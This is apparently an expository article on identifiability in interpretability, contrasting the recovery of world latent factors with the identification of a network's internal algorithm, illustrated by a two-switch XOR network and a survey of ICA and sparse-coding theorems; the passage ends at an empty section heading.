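# World factors and internal variables: two identifiability questions in neural network interpretability

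## Two questions about one network

Neural network interpretability is the study of how trained networks turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a chain of simple numerical operations, and training sets their constants, which are called weights. When the network processes a sentence or an image, each operation produces a number, and the numbers at one stage are that layer's activations. Anyone who has the weights can read all of these numbers, but it is harder to tell what they represent, and interpretability research tries to find out. A pattern of activations might represent the sentiment of a sentence, the position of a chess piece, or an intermediate result used only within the calculation.

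A claim of this kind can be right because the pattern corresponds to something in the world that shaped the data, or because it corresponds to a step in the network's computation. Each possibility has its own body of theory. Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, studies when observers can recover the hidden factors behind their observations. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained networks and find which internal variables produce the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, requires a mechanistic explanation to predict new examples and to be testable by intervening on the network, but does not require it to describe the world outside the network.

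### Notation and vocabulary

The world latents, z, are the factors that generated the data. For a network trained on lists of board-game moves, these could be the pieces on the board. A process g, unknown to the observer, turns the latents into an input, x = g(z). The network map f, fixed by the weights, turns that input into activations at a chosen layer, a = f(x). An observer's mixing function is the map from the latents to what they observe. It is g if they observe inputs, and g followed by f if they observe activations.

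The world question is whether an observer can recover z from a. The network question is whether a single high-level causal model describes how the network gets from x to its output. Such a model is a simple algorithm, written as variables and the functions that link them.

Both questions are about identifiability. A quantity is identifiable when stated evidence and assumptions determine it, though often only up to an equivalence class, a set of answers that fit the evidence equally well. For example, a listener with a recording of two unseen singers might separate the voices perfectly and still not know which singer to call the first, or whether the fainter one sang softly or stood far from the microphone. The voices are then identifiable up to order and scale. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, defines an identifiable quantity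 as one that has the same value for every hypothesis in an equivalence class and different values across classes. Measuring the quantity therefore identifies the class but not the hypothesis within it.

The two questions are easy to confuse because the word "feature" has two uses, which Joshi and colleagues separate in an appendix. In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is a unit that researchers can extract from the model: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, or a node in a circuit (a small subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). In causal representation learning, the features are the latent factors z, which generated x through g. The sentence "the model has learned the true features" can therefore make two different claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

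Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, conflates the two questions. The post describes mechanistic interpretability and causal representation learning as both studying learned computation, the first focusing on circuits and the second on variables. In its translation table, a direction in activation space corresponds to a "causal variable". This correspondence holds only if causal representation learning recovers the network's own variables. In the usual form of the theory, it recovers the factors behind x, which exist whether or not anyone trains a network. Song comes closer to the difference later in the post, writing that mechanistic interpretability starts with a known mechanism, the network's wiring, while causal representation learning starts without knowing what the variables are.

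Joshi and colleagues suggest a more careful way to join the fields. They treat the assumption of generating factors as a specification of which features are interesting (statistically independent ones, for instance), not as a claim about reality. Researchers can then apply the theorems to activations without believing in any true z, and learn whether coordinates of the specified kind are unique, though not whether the network computes with them.

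### A network with two switches

A very small network is enough to keep the questions apart. Its input is the state of two switches, z1 and z2, each 0 when off and 1 when on. The input copies them directly, so x1 = z1 and x2 = z2. Two hidden neurons and one output follow:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2h2

ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The activations a are the pair (h1, h2).

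| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one switch is on. This function is exclusive or, XOR for short.

### Recovering the switches

The answer to the world question is no for the hidden layer. Inputs 01 and 10 produce the same hidden state, (1, 0), so which switch was on cannot be determined from that layer or anything downstream of it. If the switches are fair and independent, the best possible guess at z1 from the hidden layer is right three times in four, because it is always right when the switches agree and right half the time when they differ. A larger dataset does not improve this accuracy. The layer does preserve the number of switches that are on.

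An observer of the inputs sees a copy of z but doesn't know it is a copy, because g is unknown in the world question. This observer has only the four input patterns and their frequencies. Suppose again that the switches are fair and independent, so that each pattern appears a quarter of the time. Now take a rival pair of factors, w1 = z1 XOR z2 and w2 = z2. In the rival world, w2 sets the second input and w1 determines whether the first input differs from it. The factors w1 and w2 are also fair and independent, and they produce the same inputs at the same rates, so no amount of data can distinguish the two worlds.

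The rival is one of 24 one-to-one ways to recode four states as two bits. When the four states are equally likely, each of these recodings yields a pair of fair, independent bits.

This changes if the switches are biased. Suppose each is on with probability 0.8, still independently. Then w1 is 1 with probability 0.32, because the switches can differ in two ways, each with probability 0.16. For w1 and z2 both to be 1, the first switch must be off and the second on, which has probability 0.16. If w1 and z2 were independent, that probability would be 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.256. The rival pair is therefore dependent, and an observer who assumes that the true factors are independent can reject it. Only eight of the 24 recodings give independent factors. They combine the two orders of the switches with the four ways of swapping "on" and "off", so the switches are identifiable up to order and flipping.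 An observer who also knew that "on" was the more common state could rule out the flips.

The general result comes from independent component analysis, which recovers independent sources from their mixtures without knowing how they were mixed. *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields* (Yeredor, 2010) covers sources and mixtures that take finitely many values, and for binary values addition is XOR. In the two-switch case, the rival factor w1 is 1 when z1 is on if z2 = 0, and when z1 is off if z2 = 1. The probability that w1 is 1 is therefore the same for both values of z2, making w1 independent of z2, only if z1 is fair. Yeredor proves that sources mixed in this way are identifiable if and only if none of them is uniform, so one fair switch prevents recovery even when the other is biased. The corresponding theorem for real-valued sources allows one source to be Gaussian.

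Identifying the switches as the real factors required the assumption of independence as well as the biased data. If w1 and w2 were the real factors and happened to depend on each other in just this way, the same data would appear, and the assumption would pick out the wrong pair. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), a paper on machine-led scientific discovery, states that in learning from observation alone, infinitely many representations fit the data equally well, and only a suitable prior assumption selects among them. Two switches allow only 24 candidates, but choosing among them still requires an assumption.

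### Reading the hidden layer

The network question concerns the steps from x to y, and here the observer can know much more. The three equations specify the whole network, but they do not settle how it computes XOR.

Researchers often start with a probe, a small model trained to predict a labelled property from activations. In the switch network, h1 is the number of switches on, h2 is AND (both on), h1 − h2 is OR (at least one on), and h1 − 2h2 is XOR. A linear probe reads all four without error, so its success doesn't show which of them the output depends on. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a study of language models that reason in activations instead of written words, makes the same distinction between information that is present in activations and information that has a causal role in the result.

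Researchers often blur this distinction in their wording. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims with the evidence behind them and found that roughly half can be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports. They attribute this to loose terminology, such as the verb "encodes", rather than to unreliable findings.

Probes need labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them: it is a second model, trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. Training minimises

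E[‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖²] + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

where φ turns activations into entries, ψ turns entries back into activations, and the last term penalises the total size of the entries. For the switch network the best dictionary can be worked out by hand. Among dictionaries of unit-length directions that rebuild the hidden states exactly, the penalty is lowest for one that contains the direction (1, 0) and the direction of (2, 1). The first entry is active when exactly one switch is on, and the second when both are.

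Each entry has a meaning that anyone could name, and neither is a switch. Only the first affects the output, which their activity does not show. Along the direction (2, 1), h1 − 2h2 is always zero, so deleting the second entry, an active and interpretable feature in the first sense of the word, leaves y unchanged. SAEs are useful as a source of candidates, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* introduces them. Low reconstruction error with few active entries does not establish that the candidates are unique, as Joshi and colleagues point out, or that the network computes with them.

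### Testing accounts by intervention

Deleting an entry is an intervention because it sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. An internal causal variable is defined by interventions. It is a quantity in an account of the network that researchers can set, and setting it changes the output as the account predicts.

Correct outputs alone don't guarantee that a network's parts behave like the variables of a proposed causal model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a one-layer network that computes AND perfectly on all four inputs, but whose parts, under intervention, didn't behave like the variables of the simple AND model aligned with it. One training step that targeted its behavior under intervention corrected this without changing the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

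The usual test is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a base input but replace some of its activations with the values they take on a source input. They make the matching replacement in the high-level causal model and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which the outputs agree. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines the high-level model as an abstraction of the network under a given alignment if the outputs agree for every such pair of interventions. This relation is called causal abstraction, and it has stricter formal versions.

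Consider first an account with two variables. Neuron 1 holds OR, neuron 2 holds AND, and the output is on when OR is true and AND is false. Four base inputs and four source inputs make 16 pairs, and swapping one neuron between them leads to six hidden states:

| h1, h2 | Pairs out of 16 | y | On or off at threshold 0.5 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | off | off |
| 1, 0 | 6 | 1 | on | on |
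| 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | off | off |
| 2, 0 | 3 | 2 | on | on |
| 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | off | off |
| 0, 1 | 1 | −2 | off | off |

If an output above 0.5 counts as on, the account passes every test and its IIA is 1.

The tests can still rule out some accounts. If the last step is changed to "the output is on when OR and AND differ", the account still gives the right answer for every ordinary input, but it fails the one interchange that turns OR off and AND on. Suppose instead that neuron 1 alone holds the count of switches that are on, as the probe suggested, and that the output is on when the count is one. This account fails in 5 of the 16 pairs. For example, when the base is 00 and the source is 11, neuron 1 takes the value 2, so the account predicts off, but the output is 2. The network therefore does not use the count in neuron 1 as a variable in its computation, even though a probe can read it there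 without error.

The count does pass if both neurons hold it jointly. An account in which the two neurons together already hold XOR, and the last step merely reads it out, also passes. Both pass easily because the interchange replaces the whole hidden layer, so the output has to be what the source input would have produced.

Three accounts now have perfect scores: OR and AND in separate neurons, a joint count, and a joint XOR. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) enumerated the explanations of small trained XOR networks and found far more rival accounts.

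Fewer accounts pass a stricter standard that requires the network's exact numerical output to match the account's prediction. The first account fails, matching in 10 of 16 pairs, because its mixed settings give 2, −1 and −2 where it predicts 1, 0 and 0. The joint count and the joint XOR still pass, because their interchanges produce only hidden states that some real input produces. Which standard to apply is a choice, and the lenient one has good precedent. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares a network with an algorithm by the network's top-ranked answer, which ignores the exact probabilities much as the threshold ignores the exact value of y.

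OR and AND can also be recovered by looking for variables beyond single neurons. Researchers can apply an alignment map, which is an invertible change of coordinates on the activations, make the replacement in the new coordinates, and then map back. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines distributed interventions of this kind. Here the new coordinates could be h1 − h2, which equals OR, and h2, which equals AND. The output is then OR minus AND, and an account with that subtraction as its last step matches the network exactly in all 16 pairs. The exact standard therefore rules out assigning OR and AND to separate neurons, but it still allows them as variables.

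### Conflict and grain

Having several explanations that pass the tests is a problem only if they are incompatible. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible when they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations at different levels of abstraction can be compatible.

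The joint count and the joint XOR differ only in level of detail. XOR is the count with 0 and 2 merged, so the count determines XOR. The two accounts are compatible, just as a temperature can be both "minus four degrees" and "below freezing". The XOR account omits that the hidden layer distinguishes 00 from 11, and it would be false if read as saying that the layer holds only XOR.

The account in which separate neurons hold OR and AND is incompatible with the one in which the two neurons jointly hold a count. On ordinary inputs both accounts carry the same information, because the pair (OR, AND) takes three values, which correspond to counts of 0, 1 and 2. They disagree about what the individual neurons mean. If the neurons hold separate variables, an experimenter can change OR without changing AND, and the hidden state (2, 0) has a definite meaning, whereas if the variable is the count,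 (2, 0) doesn't correspond to any count. With thresholded outputs, each account passes its own tests, so the scores can't be used to choose between them. Treating the count as only a summary of OR and AND would remove the conflict, but it would also mean giving up the claim that the pair of neurons is the smallest part with a meaning.

The joint XOR account conflicts with the first account in the same way if it is a claim about the smallest meaningful part. It also places XOR in the hidden layer, whereas in the first account that layer contains only what is needed to compute it.

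### Why one answer does not supply the other

The two questions are connected in one way. A layer cannot hold a variable whose value its activations do not determine, so the loss of z1 in the hidden layer rules out any account on which that layer stores the two switches separately. Interchange scores would not reveal this. If we assume that the hidden layer copies both inputs and the last step computes XOR, we still predict every output correctly when the whole layer is swapped. That account fails only because the state (1, 0) would have to represent both 01 and 10.

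Evidence that helps answer one question may not help answer the other. Suppose the switches change from fair to on with probability 0.8. An observer of the inputs who assumes independence can then answer the world question up to order and flipping. The network's weights, the four inputs and the 16 pairs are unchanged, so the three accounts that passed every interchange at the threshold still do. Only scores below 100% change, because the failing pairs now have different probabilities. The account with the count in neuron 1 alone drops from 69% to 56% when base and source inputs follow the new frequencies.

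Moving from thresholded to exact outputs has the reverse effect. It rules out OR and AND in separate neurons. It doesn't help determine whether the switches or the rival pair generated the inputs, because both candidates for z produce the same x, and f takes x as its input.

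## Theorems on recovering the factors that generated the data

An observer could recover the two biased switches partly because they have only four joint states, and few recodings of four states keep the factors independent. Many factors, such as the loudness of a voice or the position of an object, vary continuously, so the observer has infinitely many recodings to rule out. Most theorems about continuous factors grew out of independent component analysis (ICA), which the switch example used in its binary form.

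### Linear mixtures

Basic ICA assumes linear mixing, x = Bz, where B is an invertible matrix and the latents z are independent. Three microphones in a room with three speakers roughly fit this model because each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. The observer knows the distribution of x, as if from unlimited recordings, but not B or z. The "true" factors are the original voices.

As with the two singers, the observer can recover the voices only up to order and scale. For example, doubling one voice and halving its column of B leaves every recording unchanged.

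Independence alone is not enough to get that far. Two independent standard normal variables have the joint density

p(z1, z2) = (1/2π) exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. If every point rotates by the same angle, the cloud of points looks the same as before. The new coordinates are again independent standard normals, yet each is a blend of both originals.

Other distributions lack this symmetry. Two independent variables uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which a point near the right-hand corner must have a vertical coordinate near zero. The new coordinates are therefore dependent, and an observer who assumes the factors are independent can reject them.

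Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a general proof that works in the same way. After removing correlations and setting all variances to one, any rival set of independent factors must have the form w = Rz, where R is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The log-density of independent variables is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its mixed second derivatives are all zero. For w, this condition means that the matrix

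R diag(ℓ1″(z1), …, ℓn″(zn)) Rᵀ

is diagonal at every point, where ℓi is the log-density of zi. For a standard normal variable ℓi″ is −1 everywhere, so every R passes. For other smooth densities ℓi″ varies, and there is a point at which the n values all differ. At that point, a standard fact about eigenvectors leaves only the matrices R that reorder the factors or flip their signs. This is still possible with one normal (Gaussian) factor, which is why the theorem allows one.

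### Why nonlinear mixtures are different

Suppose now that g can be any smooth invertible function. Rivals no longer have to be rotations by a single angle, and a rotation whose angle grows with distance from the origin is enough to prevent recovery. Take two independent standard normal latents, describe each point by its distance r from the origin and its angle θ in radians, and define

T(r, θ) = (r, θ + r)

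T moves the point (1, 0) to (cos 1, sin 1), which is about (0.54, 0.84), and the point (2, 0) to about (−0.83, 1.82). Raising z1 from 1 to 2 while z2 stays at zero therefore changes both coordinates of w = T(z), so the new factors mix the old ones.

They also have the same joint distribution. T rotates each circle centered at the origin by an angle equal to its radius, so it leaves r unchanged. It also preserves area, because the area element in polar coordinates is r dr dθ and the matrix of derivatives of (r, θ + r) has determinant 1. Since the normal density depends only on r, the density at every point is the same before and after T is applied. So w1 and w2 are independent standard normals.

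A second world, in which w1 and w2 are the real factors, has the mixing function g′(w) = g(T⁻¹(w)). The inverse T⁻¹ turns each point back by its distance. Because T and T⁻¹ are both continuously differentiable, g′ is a permissible mixing function if g is. Since g′(w) = g(z) = x, the two worlds produce the same inputs, one by one, with the same frequencies. A method that uses only x, or activations computed from x, must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

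Requiring the factors to be non-Gaussian, which solved the linear case, does not help here. Let z1 and z2 be independent continuous factors with strictly increasing cumulative distribution functions F1 and F2, so that Fi(zi) is the probability of a value below zi. Each Fi(zi) is uniform between 0 and 1. Applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal's cumulative distribution function Φ, turns these two uniform variables into independent standard normals. T can then mix them, and Φ followed by Fi⁻¹ returns each coordinate to its original distribution. For example, if the factors are uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0) after Φ⁻¹, (0.54, 0.84) after T, and (0.71, 0.80) after Φ. The resulting variables are independent and have the original distributions, but they mix the original factors. With more than two factors, the same construction works on any pair.

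An older construction shows how wide the choice of rivals is. As Hyvärinen and colleagues recount, Darmois showed in 1952 that for any two variables x1 and x2, the quantity

P(x2 < ξ2 | x1 = ξ1)

evaluated at the observed values ξ1 and ξ2, is independent of x1. An observer can first transform the data so that x1 is almost any function of them, then use this formula to supply an independent partner. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised the construction slightly in 1999. Nearly any quantity that someone can compute from the data can therefore pose as an independent factor. The argument does assume that the samples are unrelated to one another and all come from one distribution, and several theorems restore recovery by dropping that assumption.

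### Data from changing conditions

Suppose the same latents and g generate x in several known settings, such as different subjects in a medical study, but the distributions of the latents differ between settings. The observer sees x and a label for the setting it came from, called an auxiliary variable.

The proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch assumes that the latents are independent within each setting t, with log-densities of the form

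log pt(zi) = bi(zi) + λt,i qi(zi)

Here bi and qi are fixed functions, and only the number λt,i depends on the setting. The log-density of x is the sum of these terms plus a correction for how g stretches volume. The correction and the bi are the same in every setting, so subtracting the log-density in setting 0 removes them:

log pt(x) − log p0(x) = Σi (λt,i − λ0,i) qi(zi)

Another model with factors w and functions q̃i must produce the same differences, which gives equations relating the two models. If there are more settings than latents, and the settings vary enough, solving these equations shows that each q̃i(wi) is a linear combination of the qi(zi). Linear ICA then separates the qi(zi) if the latents are also independent in the pooled data.

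Changes in setting make the rotation T detectable. In a setting where z1 has variance 4 and z2 has variance 1, the density is constant along ellipses instead of circles, so T no longer preserves the density, and the factors w1 and w2 become dependent.

The observer recovers qi(zi), not zi itself. If a setting changes only the variance of normally distributed factors, qi(zi) is zi², so the observer learns the size of each factor but not its sign. Time series provide another way to recover the factors. Independent factors must remain independent when one of them is shifted in time, so a rival set of factors must satisfy many more constraints. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that if the factors depend strongly enough on their own past and are sufficiently non-Gaussian, the observer recovers them up to order and a monotonic function of each.

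### Interventions on the latents

It is unnatural to assume that factors are independent when one causes another. Let z1 be rainfall and let z2 = z1 + u be the level of a river, where u covers everything else that affects the level. An observer of landscape photographs could take z1 and u as the factors instead of z1 and z2, since z1 and u are independent and determine the same scene. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, call this alternative a spurious ICA solution.

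An intervention that changes only the distribution of u, such as a new upstream factory, does not distinguish the accounts, but a perfect intervention does because it removes the influence of all the causes of the variable it sets. If engineers use a dam to set the river level regardless of rainfall, then z2 − z1, which the rival account treats as an independent factor, falls as rainfall rises. The rival account cannot explain this dependence because it has no causal link between its factors.

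These theorems assume that the observer has inputs from several environments, all with the same mixing function. The observer knows the number of latents, but not the latents themselves, their causal graph, the mixing function, or which latent each intervention targeted. For two latents, one environment without intervention and one perfect intervention on each latent are enough to identify the true latents, meaning the variables on which the interventions act, provided the distributions are not finely tuned to one another. For any number of latents, two different perfect interventions on each are enough.

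von Kügelgen and colleagues prove recovery up to an invertible smooth function of each latent, and a reordering that respects the causal graph. A river level in metres and its logarithm therefore count as the same answer. More interventional data would not remove this freedom, but the strength of each causal influence is the same in all the remaining answers. The cost is in the evidence: someone must intervene on every latent without yet knowing what the latents are.

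### Sparse mixing and sparse factors

Sparsity can replace both kinds of extra data. The mixing itself can be sparse. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) describes an example from linear factor analysis, where the observer has many measurements, x = Bz plus noise, and does not know B, z or the noise level. An anchor feature is a measurement that depends on only one factor. If every factor has at least two anchor features, B is determined up to the order and sign of its columns, because a rotation that mixed the factors would make some anchor features depend on more than one. This holds even for Gaussian factors. The noise still leaves the values of the factors uncertain.

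The latents can also be sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Suppose the observed activations are a = Dz, where z is the vector of latents, at most k of them active, and D is an unknown dictionary with one column, or direction, for each latent. There may be more latents than activations. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) uses a classical condition on the spark of D, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns. If the spark exceeds 2k and the latents cover all combinations of up to k active entries, D and z are identifiable up to the order and scale of the latents.

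The number 2k comes from comparing two candidate codes, z and z′. If Dz = Dz′, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If z and z′ were different, 2k or fewer columns of D would be linearly dependent.

The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the plane are a small example. Any two are linearly independent but the three together are not, so the spark is 3. If only one latent is active at a time, the activations lie on three lines through the origin, and an observer can read the directions off those lines. If two can be active at once, this no longer works. The activation (1, 1) could then come from the third latent alone or from the first two together.

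Sparse autoencoders aim at this kind of decomposition, but Squires and Ravikumar point out that the usual class of models lacks the guarantee because it does not include the spark condition. Training on the same activations also does not always produce the same dictionary.

### From linear activations to sparse codes

The sparse theorem assumes that activations are linear in the latents, while the world question allows an arbitrary g and a highly nonlinear f. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) proposes to close this gap in two steps. The first uses a 2024 theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues, under which a network that classifies inputs perfectly has activations that are a linear function of the latents, so it has inverted the nonlinear part of g. The second recovers the latents from those activations using compressed sensing, the theory of recovering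 sparse signals from few measurements. With N possible latents and K active, the number of activations must exceed a constant times K log(N/K). For a million latents with a hundred active, this bound is about 920 times the constant.

They illustrate linearity with pictures. The activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball come close to the activations for a picture of both. In ten further examples, the sums beat a baseline in the network's activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). This is evidence that the activations are approximately additive for some pairs of objects, but the argument requires linearity across all the latents.

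The conditions for these steps also do not match. The classification theorem requires as many activations as latents and puts the latents on a sphere, where they are usually dense. The sparse step is useful when there are fewer activations than latents, and it requires most latents to be zero. Klindt and colleagues list both mismatches as limitations. For next-token predictors, linearity is often hypothesized rather than proved; Squires and Ravikumar call it the linear representation hypothesis.

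Basic compressed sensing assumes that D is known, but in sparse coding an observer of activations must learn it. Finding the sparsest code is also computationally hard, and Klindt and colleagues report that the encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder is too simple for optimal recovery. Another problem is that the representation can lose the relations between factors. If a scene's representation is the sum of its parts, a blue triangle with a red square gets the same sum as a blue square with a red triangle, unless the latents include combinations such as "blue triangle".

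The meaning of "true" is also less settled here. Klindt and colleagues mostly treat z as the cause of the data, and concede that this resembles positing an ideal Platonic reality. They add that their argument also works if z is a set of features extracted from the data. Nobody can compare extracted codes with unknown latents, so they use interpretability as a proxy for recovery, assuming that a true factor is easier to interpret than a mixture of several. If a person can name an entry, that is evidence of recovery only to the extent that this assumption holds.

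### Enough dimensions and too few

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, replace the sphere with a more general set-up and work out how many activations the linear step needs. They assume that the probability of a label y depends on the latents through

p(y | z) = softmax(Vz)

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and V is an unknown matrix. The logarithm of the odds between any two labels is then linear in z. A network learns activations a and a linear readout U, with predictions softmax(Ua). The latents, g and V are unknown, and the rank of V after centring its rows, n′, is the number of independent combinations of latents that affect the labels.

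If the layer has at least n′ dimensions, every network that reaches the lowest possible loss satisfies

a = Dz + s(z), with UD = V

where the readout is also centred and does not use s(z). The proof is short. At the lowest loss, the predicted probabilities equal the real ones, and so do the log-odds. The network's log-odds are linear in a, and the real ones are linear in z, so the part of a that the readout uses must be linear in z.

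The theorem depends on the assumption that the log-odds of the labels are linear in the latents. If they were linear in z1³ instead of z1, the same proof would show that the activations are linear in z1³. The "true" latents are those in which the log-odds are linear, and the theorem recovers only the n′ combinations of them that affect the labels. A task with ten labels can determine at most nine such combinations.

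If the layer has fewer than n′ dimensions, the best encoder is generically nonlinear. A linear encoder must map some direction of the latents to zero, even though the label probabilities vary along it. A small local change to the encoder would then lower the loss. Zhou and Klindt tested this with n′ = 8, layers of 2 to 10 dimensions and three latent distributions. A nonlinear encoder did better than a linear one in every case with fewer than eight dimensions, and both came close to a perfect fit with eight or more.

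The distinction between the number of latents and n′ partly repairs the two-step argument. If a thousand sparse latents affect the labels only through fifty weighted sums, fifty activations are enough for linearity. If the matrix of weighted sums also meets the spark condition, the learned D inherits it, and the activations determine the sparse latents. But if the labels depend on a thousand independent combinations, fifty activations are too few, and the linear step is no longer justified. The proof of nonlinearity also requires latents that fill a region of space. Exactly sparse latents lie on thin slices, so the proof does not strictly cover them.

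Even in the favourable case, the observer has to find D. In simulations, sparse inference recovered the latents almost perfectly when they were labelled. Dictionary learning without labels reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 when one latent was active at a time, and a lower correlation when more were active.

A separate theorem gives conditions under which each neuron represents a single latent. It assumes that the label is generated before the latents, as when someone thinks of a digit and then draws it. Given the label, the latents are non-negative and exponentially distributed, with the same entropy for every label. The layer must have exactly as many neurons as there are latents, and its activations must be non-negative and have the least energy possible for a fixed variance within labels. The activations then match the latents up to order and positive scale. In simulations, dropping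 the requirement that latents be non-negative substantially weakened the alignment between neurons and latents.

The latents of real systems are unobserved, so Zhou and Klindt instead tested whether more interpretable neurons have closer counterparts in other systems. This held in all twelve comparisons between image models, and the relationship was weaker between language models. Between two macaques, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant (0.158 and 0.135). The theory would predict matching neurons, but two systems can also share factors that did not generate the data.

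### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, define these two kinds of agreement separately. Let f and f′ be the representation functions of any two networks that reach the lowest expected loss on the same task, and let H be a group of permitted transformations, such as rotations. The representation is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to H if, for every such pair, some h in H satisfies

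‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε

The norm is the largest distance between the two representations over all inputs, ignoring sets of inputs with probability zero. This definition concerns the consistency of training and does not involve world latents.

Structural identifiability adds an unobserved quantity u behind the data. Let u(x) be the value of u under which x is most likely. The representation ε-nearly identifies u up to H if, for every optimal network, some h in H satisfies

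‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, as long as the transformations in H cannot stretch distances without limit, because two representations close to the same u are close to each other. The converse fails because a training method that always returned T(z) would be consistent but would always return the wrong factors. The 2021 result by Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues is statistical in this sense, since it shows that optimal next-token predictors agree with each other in their final representations up to a linear map.

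Nelson and colleagues extend consistency to earlier layers. If a network's outputs are identifiable, and the part of the network after a layer changes local distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then that layer is nearly identifiable up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. The tolerance shrinks slowly: for L = 0.01 the square root is still 0.14. Applying linear ICA to the activations can then reduce the remaining freedom to order and sign, at the cost of a larger error.

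Their structural theorem also requires that the latents be independent and non-Gaussian, that g nearly preserve local distances, and that the model be an autoencoder that reconstructs its inputs perfectly. The distance condition excludes the rotation T, which stretches some distances by a factor of about 1.6 at radius 1 and 3.3 at radius 3, so if g preserves distances, the rival g′ does not. Images of a white square sliding sideways meet the condition, because a small shift changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the square's size also varies, a shift changes more pixels for a larger square, and g preserves distances only within bounds.

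The experiments differ in the same way. One measured consistency between two separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-160M. Their average mismatch was 0.219 of the representation's diameter after the best reordering of coordinates and 0.131 after the best linear map. Another supports structural recovery on four image datasets whose factors were known in advance. Applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised a score for how far each coordinate carries a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best specialised model scored 0.59.

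### One condition behind many theorems

The framework of Squires and Ravikumar gives these results a common form. The observer knows the distribution of a layer's activations, but not the concepts behind them, the concepts' distribution Q, or the mixing K that turns concepts into activations. K may be random, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose an activation is on half the time. It might be on exactly when a concept is present, with the concept present half the time. Or the concept might be present three quarters of the time, with the activation on in two thirds of those cases and never otherwise. The activation's distribution is the same in both cases, but when the activation is off, the concept is always absent in the first case and has an even chance of being present in the second.

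Their main theorem rules out such cases by restricting the mixing to continuous invertible functions, possibly followed by a fixed kind of noise, and requiring all the permitted distributions to cover the same concept space. If every recoding of the concepts that keeps both Q and K within their assumed classes belongs to a group G, then the model is identifiable up to G.

In linear ICA, the linear recodings that can keep the factors independent with unit variance are the rotations and reflections. If the factors must also be non-Gaussian, only reorderings and sign flips remain. Squires and Ravikumar list only the reorderings, although sign flips satisfy the same assumptions. In nonlinear ICA, any smooth invertible recoding keeps the mixing in its class, and the recoding T also keeps the factors independent. Recovery fails because T meets both conditions. An added assumption helps only if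 it makes such recodings violate at least one of them.

The "true" concepts are now the variables of whichever model in the assumed class generated the activations. They are world latents only if the mixing in that model is g followed by f.

| Result | Observed | Unknown | "True" refers to | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ICA | x | B, z | Independent sources in the mixture | Order, scale, sign |
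| Changing settings | x and its setting | g, z, densities | Factors independent in every setting | Order, a function of each factor |
| Interventions | x from several environments | g, z, causal graph, targets | Variables that interventions act on | Order within the graph, an invertible function of each |
| Anchor features | x | B, z, noise level | Factors with measurements of their own | Order and sign in B |
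| Sparse dictionary | a | D, z | Sparse sources of the activations | Order, scale |
| Supervised learning, enough dimensions | Inputs, labels, a | g, z, V | Factors in which label log-odds are linear | A linear map, anything the labels do not depend on |
| Supervised learning, one latent per neuron | Inputs, labels, a | g, z, V | Non-negative factors drawn after the label | Order, positive scale |
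| Supervised learning, sparse latents | Inputs, labels, a | g, z, V | Sparse factors measured by the labels | Order and scale, if D is also learned |
| Statistical identifiability | Representations from separate runs | The map between runs | Nothing outside the networks | A map in H, an error up to ε |
| Structural identifiability | x and an autoencoder's code | g, u | Independent factors behind a nearly distance-preserving g | Order, sign, a small error |
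| Concept extraction | a | Q, K | Concepts in the model assumed to generate a | A recoding in G |

### Where the network's algorithm comes in

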